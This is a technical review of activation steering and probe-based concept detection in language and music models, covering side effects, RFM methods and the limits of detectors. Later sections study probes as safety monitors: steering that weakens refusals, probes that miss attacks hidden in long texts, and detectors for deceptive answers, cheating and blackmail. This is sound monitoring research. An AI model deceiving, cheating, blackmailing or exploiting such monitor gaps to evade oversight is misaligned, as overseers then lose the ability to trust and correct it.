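Steering a concept can change many other traits while the text remains fluent. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, taking the initiative and admitting uncertainty, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. They extracted vectors by difference in means, added them to every token at one block, and used only strengths that kept the text fluent. For each vector, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

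Steering one behaviour typically shifted 22 to 33 others, as between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and unsteered behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The median shift was only 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of steering strengths, but random directions shifted scores by 0.007. A user might not notice any one of these changes, but two dozen together could make a model feel quite different.

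About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, which ran from terse answers to long, explanatory, proactive ones. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern accounted for at most 10% of the variation, so steering seems to link behaviours that usually vary more independently. Someone who steers a model toward a mood should therefore check whether its answers have also become more elaborate or more curt.

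The best measure of vector similarity that Ong and colleagues tried accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that a dot product is the same in either order, while side effects often depend on which concept is steered. Steering the smaller Gemma model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of concepts with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, as in this example.

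That can happen because the vector that steers a behaviour needn't be the direction that detects it in later activations. For example, suppose behaviour A has the steering vector (1, 0) and the detecting direction (1, −0.5), while B has the steering vector (0, 1) and the detecting direction (0.5, 1). Steering A changes B by (1, 0)·(0.5, 1) = 0.5, and steering B changes A by (0, 1)·(1, −0.5) = −0.5. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so we would have expected no side effect if we had only checked their overlap.

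Ong and colleagues used this idea to predict side effects. They used unsteered answers to train a probe for each behaviour and a linear map from activations at the steered block to activations a few blocks later. They then passed the steering vector through the map and took the dot product of the result with each probe. For the side effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was less good at ranking all the side effects by size and direction, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.39. It can help researchers choose which side effects to test first, but is not a substitute for testing.

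A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 headline behaviours. The exact number of side effects is therefore uncertain.

Several studies that Ong and colleagues cite found that steering toward harmless behaviours or output styles can weaken refusals. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction failed to predict its measured effect on refusals, so a small overlap doesn't show that the vector is safe. Anyone who deploys a steered model should repeat its safety tests with the vector switched on.

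These vectors didn't come from an RFM. RFM steering makes smaller changes at more blocks, which might keep each activation closer to its usual range or might let side effects build up more.

### Effect and cost in a music generator

*Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* tests both the intended effects and the side effects of steering with RFM directions. Its method, MusicRFM, steers MusicGen-Large, a 48-block model that generates music rather than text from a written description. The researchers trained RFMs on synthetic clips with known notes, chords, tempos and other attributes. They then steered MusicGen-Large toward each of the 12 notes as it generated music from 250 descriptions.

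They measured the side effects of steering in two ways. A separate model called CLAP scored how well each clip matched its description, and the Fréchet distance measured how much the steered clips as a group differed from unsteered ones. To check for the target note, they used a trained probe and analysed the sound directly to find the strongest note.

| Condition | Target note, by probe | Target note strongest in the sound | Match to description (CLAP) | Fréchet distance |
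|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 0.332 | – |
| Note named in the prompt | 43.6% | 36.0% | 0.342 | 0.107 |
| RFM, coefficient 0.15 | 23.1% | 18.5% | 0.315 | 0.113 |
| RFM, coefficient 0.30 | 46.1% | 34.5% | 0.311 | 0.130 |
| RFM, coefficient 0.45 | 68.4% | 52.5% | 0.318 | 0.138 |
| RFM, coefficient 0.60 | 82.4% | 66.5% | 0.303 | 0.180 |
| Note named, plus RFM at 0.60 | 95.2% | 85.1% | 0.329 | 0.159 |

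The paper's headline result, a rise in accuracy from 0.23 to 0.82, compares the weakest steering with the strongest. The paper doesn't report accuracy without steering, but guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The strongest steering lowered the CLAP score by about 0.03, or 9%, which is a small drop for so much control over the note.

The probe is an RFM trained on the same synthetic clips as the steering vectors, so the direct analysis of the sound is better evidence. The direct analysis gives lower figures than the probe but shows the same steady rise. Naming the note in the prompt worked about as well as steering at 0.30, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

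The trade-off was worse for other attributes, where steering can change the music a great deal while barely strengthening the intended attribute. For time signatures, raising the coefficient from 0.15 to 0.60 increased accuracy only from 17.2% to 24.5%, where chance is 12.5%. The CLAP score fell from 0.320 to 0.264, and the Fréchet distance tripled.

### Fewer blocks and fewer steps

The results in the table already include two measures to limit the damage. When the researchers instead used the usual procedure for language models, pushing equally at every block and every step, the sound became noticeably worse. At a fixed coefficient, this version reached 96.4% accuracy, but its CLAP score was only 0.155, less than half the unsteered value.

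One remedy gives more weight to blocks whose probes predict the attribute well. The researchers rescale each block's probe score to a number s between 0 and 1, then multiply the push by s^(1/0.95). The weights are therefore almost proportional to the scores (s = 0.5 gives a weight of about 0.48). This lowered the Fréchet distance from 0.599 to 0.465 and raised CLAP to 0.194, with almost no loss of accuracy. Three nearly identical weightings gave CLAP scores from 0.166 to 0.186, so some of the CLAP gain may be chance.

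Skipping some blocks or steps entirely helped more. Steering only the 12 blocks with the best probes gave 88.2% accuracy and a CLAP score of 0.263. Steering all the blocks at a random 45% of the steps gave 88.4% and 0.287. Skipping steps thus kept the music closer to its description than skipping blocks did, at nearly the same accuracy. The unsteered steps may let the model return to its usual range. A smaller push at every step might work as well, but these comparisons don't include one. For the main results, the researchers combined the block weights with steering at 30% of the steps.

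"Steering Language Models with Recursive Feature Machines" also tested varying the steering strength smoothly over 1,500 steps. An exponential fade did the least damage, with a CLAP score of 0.312, while a linear fade scored 0.257. The exponential fade applies about 37% less total steering than the linear one, which probably explains part of the difference. A linear increase applies as much steering as a linear fade but scored only 0.227, so steering early may do less harm than steering late. The target note's probability followed each schedule closely, so a fade also weakens the note.

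Steering toward two attributes at once lowered the CLAP score much more. With a coefficient of 0.30 for the note and additional steering toward a chord or interval, the score was 0.205, compared with 0.311 for the note alone. The probe detected the note in 77.0% of clips, up from 46.1%. The researchers suspect that steering toward both attributes makes the music less varied and therefore easier to classify.

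In a listening test, 12 people rated clips on sound quality and on how well they matched the intended attribute. For notes, the average rating was 57.1 without steering, 68.1 with equal pushes everywhere and 72.9 with block weights and skipped steps. This last method also had the highest average for chords, intervals and tempo, although its lead for tempo was negligible. The ratings combine sound quality with fit to the attribute, so they don't measure how many audible faults remained.

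The music results also cast doubt on how people choose blocks in language models. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that steering all the blocks worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, but they scored the outputs only for the concept. MusicGen-Large also did best with 24 or more blocks when judged by accuracy alone, and the harm appeared only in the other measures. Repeating the Llama test with separate scores for coherence and correct answers to unrelated questions would show whether the extra blocks do similar harm there. The same test could include skipped tokens and a strength that adapts to the input, which UC San Diego lists among the method's next steps.

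## Can the same directions detect a concept, and why should a detector also steer?

An RFM learns to distinguish activations with a concept from activations without it, so it can serve as a detector even when its vectors aren't used for steering. A detector only reads the activations, so it avoids the side effects that steering can have on the model's answers. A company could use one to monitor a model's output for toxic messages or invented facts.

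### From many blocks to one verdict

A concept that is easy to detect at one block may be hard to detect at another, so Beaglehole and colleagues combine information from all the blocks. They fit an RFM at each block and keep the top few eigenvectors of its AGOP. For each text, they project every block's activation onto that block's eigenvectors and join the projections into a list. With two eigenvectors per block, Llama 3.1 8B yields a list of 64 numbers, compared with 131,072 in one token's activations at all 32 blocks. An aggregator, which can be another RFM or a linear or logistic regression, is then trained to predict the concept from this list.

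The aggregator learns from labelled examples that weren't used to train the block probes. A probe with 4,096 inputs can fit its own training examples almost perfectly, even at a block that holds little information about the concept. An aggregator trained on those same examples couldn't distinguish the useful blocks from the others.

Steering uses one vector per block. For detection, the researchers kept one per block for toxicity, two or three for most other tasks and six for a task with six classes. The sign of a vector doesn't matter here either, because the aggregator learns how each end relates to the concept. An RFM aggregator could detect the concept even in the earlier six-point example, where both ends of the vector indicated more of it.

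### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It can mislead when a concept is rare. If 70 of 1,000 messages are toxic, a detector that never flags anything is 93% accurate.

F1 avoids this by ignoring the harmless messages that a detector correctly lets through. It combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic messages that the detector flags:

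F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector flags 60 of the 1,000 messages, including 50 of the 70 toxic ones. Its precision is 50/60, or 0.83, and its recall is 50/70, or 0.71, so its F1 is 0.77. Its accuracy is 97%, only four points above the 93% of a detector that flags nothing and has an F1 of zero.

### Large gains over asking, small gains over linear probes

The February 2025 preprint tests detection on seven benchmarks. One, the question-answering part of HaluEval, contains correct and made-up answers. Detectors built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 93.8% accuracy with RFMs at both stages and 93.5% with logistic regression at both. GPT-4o, asked whether each answer was factual, was right 65.2% of the time.

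With Gemma 2 9B, logistic regression was 92.4% accurate and the RFM 91.9%. Gemma's own answers were right only 52.7% of the time. Reading the activations was more than 25 percentage points more accurate than asking GPT-4o, while using an RFM instead of logistic regression added at most half a point.

The table gives the F1 scores of detectors built on Llama 3.3 70B for three other benchmarks. AgentHarm contains harmful and harmless requests to AI agents, ToxicChat contains messages from chatbot users, and TruthGen contains true and false statements.

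| Detector | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, then RFM | .833 | .751 | .898 |
| RFM, then linear regression | .847 | .733 | .905 |
| Linear regression at both stages | .825 | .754 | .906 |
| Logistic regression at both stages | .746 | .729 | .907 |
| RFM at the best single block | .850 | .686 | .909 |
| Asking Llama 3.3 70B | .426 | .588 | .892 |
| Asking GPT-4o | .127 | .544 | .899 |
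| ToxicChat-T5-Large | – | .772 | – |

Probes lead by a wide margin on AgentHarm and ToxicChat but hardly at all on TruthGen. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on TruthGen because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated many of the statements. RFMs clearly beat logistic regression on AgentHarm. On ToxicChat, the best detector used plain linear regression at both stages.

Combining blocks helped on ToxicChat, where the RFM's best single block scored .686, but not on AgentHarm. With Llama 3.1 8B, using RFMs at both stages lowered F1 on AgentHarm from .814 to .689. The researchers had to train both the probes and the aggregator on AgentHarm's one validation set, so a flexible aggregator may have had too few examples.

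GPT-4o scores very low on AgentHarm because it flags too few harmful requests. Its accuracy and F1 are consistent with a test set of 352 requests in which it flagged only 12 of the 176 harmful ones. The researchers asked it one short question about whether the request would be harmful for an agent to execute. A better question might have closed much of the gap.

### Two entries that can't be right

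GPT-4o has identical accuracy, F1 and error margins on HaluEval's question-answering part and its general part, which contains replies to a wider range of queries. This looks like a copying error, probably in the general column. With an accuracy of 65.2% and an F1 of .661, the hallucinations GPT-4o correctly flagged must make up 33.9% of the test set, but another method's scores on the general part imply that hallucinations make up at most about 33.2% of it. The figures are plausible for the question-answering part, so the 65.2% quoted above probably stands, but there is no reliable figure for GPT-4o on the general part.

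The preprint also reports that Gemma's own verdicts on TruthGen had an accuracy of 51.9% and an F1 of .887. At least one figure is wrong, because the highest possible F1 at that accuracy is 2 × 0.519 / 1.519, or .68. Beaglehole and colleagues write that detection is "invariably better" than asking the model. That claim holds easily if the accuracy is right, since Gemma was then close to guessing, but if the F1 is right, Gemma's verdicts were as good as nearly all of the detectors built on it.

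### What the labels contribute

The detectors were trained on labelled examples of each task, while the judge models got a question and no examples. The labelled half of HaluEval has 3,997 answers. If the made-up answers tend to be longer or more specific than the correct ones, a probe can learn that pattern, but a judge model that sees one answer at a time has no way to learn it.

ToxicChat is the only one of the seven benchmarks on which a competitor had comparable training. That competitor, ToxicChat-T5-Large, is a text classifier built for the benchmark, and it reads only the message. Its F1 score of .772 beat the best detector's .754, while their accuracy was nearly equal, at 96.83% and 96.79% respectively. Coming that close is a good result for a general method. It also suggests that much of the probes' lead over judges on the other benchmarks comes from training on labeled examples.

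This affects how to read the conclusion, quoted by UC San Diego, that models "know more than they express in responses". High detection accuracy could mean that the activations contain a correct verdict that the model doesn't express. It could also mean that the probe used its training labels, which the model never had, to combine pieces of information that no part of the model uses as a verdict. A text classifier trained on the same 3,997 answers would show how much of the 93.8% depends on the activations.

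### Newer judges and longer texts

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is now a weak baseline. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that prompting a model without giving it examples is a reasonable baseline when computing time is no concern, but that probes can do substantially better with enough training data. It also tried combining the two, with a prompt that describes what to look for and a probe that reads the resulting activations. RFM users write similar prompts for extraction, such as asking whether a fact is about Isaac Newton.

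A monthly research summary, *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), describes probes that matched or outperformed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at over 10,000 times lower cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than GPT-4o, but it is a fast, cheap model from 2025, so this result doesn't show how probes compare with the strongest judges of 2026. The low cost may matter more than a few points of accuracy, because a probe can check every message and send only the doubtful ones to a judge model. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that this combination does better than either the probe or the judge alone.

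The probes in that work also misclassified the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". Jokes about serious subjects lowered the probes' scores, and the probes made errors when harmless text contained serious content.

Long texts are another problem. The probes in the 2026 summary that average over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in long texts. If 10 consecutive tokens out of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005. The best design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, which gives 5 in this example. This design missed 3% of the attacks without training on long texts, while an ordinary attention-based probe missed 88%. Even a good RFM direction would need a similar design before anyone relied on it for long conversations.

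### Text unlike the training set

Two of the preprint's tests give some idea of how well RFM detectors work on unfamiliar data. For HaluEval's general part, Beaglehole and colleagues trained the block probes on question-answering data and only the aggregator on general replies. For FAVA, a collection of texts with factual errors, they trained the probes on its training set and took the aggregator's examples from the much smaller evaluation set. The table gives F1 scores for Gemma 2 9B.

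| Method | HaluEval general, all blocks | HaluEval general, best block | FAVA, all blocks | FAVA, best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | .712 | .679 | .633 | .550 |
| Linear regression | .695 | .651 | .580 | .508 |
| Logistic regression | .602 | .342 | .437 | .053 |

The RFM's lead over logistic regression is larger here than on the question-answering task. Logistic regression's F1 of .053 means that it flagged almost none of the errors. It may still have tended to score texts with errors above those without, in which case a different threshold would recover much of the lost F1. The RFM's lead over linear regression is small, and on FAVA it is about the size of the variation between random splits.

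The RFM also had no advantage over asking GPT-4o on FAVA, where GPT-4o reached an F1 of .660 and the RFM reached .633. LLM-Check, a method designed for hallucinations, was more accurate than the RFM (68.0% to 66.4%) but had a slightly lower F1 (.611). With 100 test texts in each split, these gaps are too small to show which method is best.

Other work on hallucination detectors points to the same weakness. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) states its finding in the title. Yeats (2026) found that statistics computed from a model's internals are related to factual errors, but that detection suffers when the data cover several subject areas. A new way of normalising the statistics raised the AUROC by more than 34 points. (AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it,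 so guessing gives 50%.)

A small example shows how normalising could matter that much. Suppose correct answers score 2 in medicine and 6 in law, while wrong answers score 3 and 7. The detector is perfect within each subject, but a wrong medical answer scores below a correct legal one. Across both subjects, only three of the four pairs of a wrong and a correct answer are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%. Subtracting each subject's average score raises it to 100%. An aggregator trained on one subject's projections could fail in the same way on another, even if the concept vectors were right for both.

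### Why a detector needn't steer

Beaglehole and colleagues consider it surprising that directions found by classification can steer a model. English and Chinese, for example, use different characters, so telling them apart is trivial. That task doesn't seem to require a direction that turns an English sentence into its Chinese translation.

They illustrate the problem with two groups of points separated by a straight line, where the shift from one group to the other is far from perpendicular to that line. For example, three points on a horizontal line could represent English sentences, and adding (2, 1) to each would give its translation.

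| English sentence | Chinese translation |
|---|---|
| (−4, 0) | (−2, 1) |
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (4, 0) | (6, 1) |

The second coordinate alone identifies the language, so (0, 1) is a perfect detecting direction. A predictor that returns the second coordinate fits all six labels, and its AGOP also points along (0, 1). But adding (0, 1) to the sentence at (0, 0) gives (0, 1), while that sentence's translation is at (2, 1). The detector would classify the result as Chinese, although it lies halfway between the translations of two different sentences.

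The correct shift, (2, 1), is a bad detector. If we scale it to length 1 and project the points onto it, the English points fall at −3.6, 0 and 3.6 and the Chinese points at −1.3, 2.2 and 5.8. The two languages alternate along the line, so no threshold separates them.

Difference in means finds the correct shift here, because the average English point is (0, 0) and the average Chinese point is (2, 1). This result depends on both groups containing the same sentences. Without the last Chinese sentence, the average Chinese point would be (0, 1), and difference in means would return the detecting direction instead.

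If real activations looked like this, steering with regression or RFM vectors should produce worse translations than steering with difference in means whenever the training sentences match. But in the tests on human languages, all the methods did about equally well. Either the detecting direction and the shift are nearly the same for languages, or later blocks correct the errors that steering introduces.

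### What the vector may be switching

A fixed vector could switch the language a model writes in even if no fixed vector could translate a sentence. The model must somehow keep track of which language it is about to write in, and its later blocks can already express a meaning in either language. The vector would then only need to change that setting, and the rest of the network would do the translating.

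The half-finished translations used as training prompts are consistent with this explanation. The probe's task is easy, but its input activations also contain information that affects the next word.

One could test this with prompts that ask for an answer in a different language from the text, such as a Chinese passage with a request for an English summary. Probes for the passage's language and the answer's language might both be almost perfect. If this account is right, only steering with the second would change the language the model writes in.

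The same idea applies to the benchmark of 512 concepts. The model's preparation for a role is part of what separates prompts with a prefix from those without one. A probe trained on these prompts learns from the effects of an instruction that already changes the output, so its direction is much more likely to change the output too.

This can't be the whole explanation, because vectors from text the model only reads can also steer it. In the Newton experiment, the vectors changed which man the model described, although the training prompts only called for a yes or no answer.

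### Directions that training may have produced

A broader explanation is that training makes models store many concepts as directions and makes later blocks read them that way. The readout layer scores each token by a weighted sum of the last activation, so raising the probability of Chinese words means moving that activation along the directions those weights respond to. Attention and feed-forward parts also begin by multiplying a rescaled activation by tables of weights, so they too can easily use a concept stored along a direction. If the same direction separates the examples, a detector will find something that the model uses.

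In line with this, *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) found one direction that separates statements supported by a source document from invented ones, across several subject areas. Adding or removing this direction while a model was writing changed how often the model invented things. Checking a statement against a document in the prompt is a narrower task than recognising any factual error, which may explain why this detector worked across subjects when others have reportedly failed on new data.

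Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, reports a similar result for deception. A difference-in-means direction, computed over the tokens of the answer, separated honest from deceptive answers to the same scenario. Its AUROC was .84 in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, and between .92 and .97 in three larger ones. This detector needed no training beyond averaging and did as well as logistic regression and a small neural network. Adding the same direction pushed the models to tell the truth even when the prompt ordered them to keep lying, and this worked better in larger models.

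These successes don't show how the directions arose, and Beaglehole and colleagues call their origin in training mysterious. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* offers a way to investigate this by following one model through its training. At each saved checkpoint, it subtracts the average activation for safe text from the average for harmful text, always at block 15, and uses the resulting direction both as a probe and for steering. If the directions detected harm long before they could steer, that would suggest that detection and steering are distinct abilities, whereas finding that both appeared together would support a shared origin.

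The way an RFM finds directions is another possible link between detection and steering, though at most it could help explain the cases in which the RFM does better than other methods. The neural feature ansatz proposes that networks weight directions by their influence on the output. If so, an algorithm that ranks directions by influence, as the RFM does, might recover the ones a network uses. But the RFM's AGOP describes how activations influence the RFM's own prediction, not the language model's next word, and a direction could matter greatly for the first and not at all for the second. This similarity also can't be the general reason why detectors steer, because difference in means and PCA steer well on many concepts without computing an AGOP.

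### Directions that detect without steering

The best detectors often aren't the best at steering, so a direction that detects a concept won't necessarily steer the model toward it. In *AxBench*, linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering toward them. Glover also mentions concurrent work on directions that detect deception well but have no effect when added to the activations.

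The forum post *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat trained* describes probes that detected cheating with an AUROC of about .85 within the conditions used for training, but suppressing their directions didn't reduce cheating. Steering with other vectors, for emotions and authorization, changed the cheating rate by as much as 52 percentage points.

The author attributes the failure to the type of intervention, since adding vectors worked and suppressing probe directions didn't. But the probes had probably learned to recognise the conditions rather than cheating itself, because they fell almost to chance on a whole condition left out of the training data. If so, that would be a simpler explanation, since there was no reason to expect suppressing their directions to work.

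In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes can identify a harmful action before the model takes it. They report three negative results in three model families. In one, they probed Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the opening of an unsafe answer. In another, they used emotion vectors in Gemma 3 27B for both detection and steering in a blackmail scenario. These results matter for steering because a probe can learn that a prompt describes a tempting situation without finding anything that determines what the model does next.

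This also limits what the February 2025 results show about monitoring. The seven benchmarks test whether a detector can tell if existing text is toxic, false or harmful, or what kind of query it is, and none tests whether a detector can predict what a model is about to do.

Even a perfect score leaves these questions open. *Probing is not enough* trained a probe for whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it and got an AUROC of 1.00. It then checked whether a plain baseline did just as well, whether the probe still worked after deleting the most suspicious part of the prompt, and whether steering along the probe's direction changed behaviour more than random directions or directions from the wrong layer. The last check matters most for a concept vector. It needs a control because Hsu and colleagues' results with random directions show that a sufficiently well-trained steering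 strength can get useful behaviour out of a direction with no meaning.

### Concepts that aren't a single direction

The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier comes from a 2024 paper by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who also found one for the months. When they moved activations around the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday changed accordingly. The models therefore use the circle to calculate their answers, and it isn't just a pattern in a plot of the activations.

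Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), so moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding the same vector gives (−1.28, 1.22). That point lies outside the circle, and its direction has shifted slightly back toward Wednesday. No fixed vector can represent "one day later", because the vector needed depends on the starting day.

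A fixed vector can still steer toward a particular day on the circle. For example, Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), and adding three times Tuesday's direction moves it to about (0.97, 1.91), which is closer in direction to Tuesday than to any other day.

How much this weakens the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. Chris Olah of Anthropic replied in 2024 that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, as long as features combine by addition and scaling a feature makes it stronger. A circle in a plane can meet that condition. Engels and colleagues later changed their title to say that not all features are "one-dimensionally linear". Beaglehole and colleagues' version of the hypothesis also allows low-dimensional subspaces.

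The RFM can in principle find such a subspace. If a label depends on both coordinates of a plane, the AGOP has two large eigenvalues, and a detector that keeps both eigenvectors can use the whole circle. For these concepts, steering with only the top eigenvector discards half of what the probe has learned.
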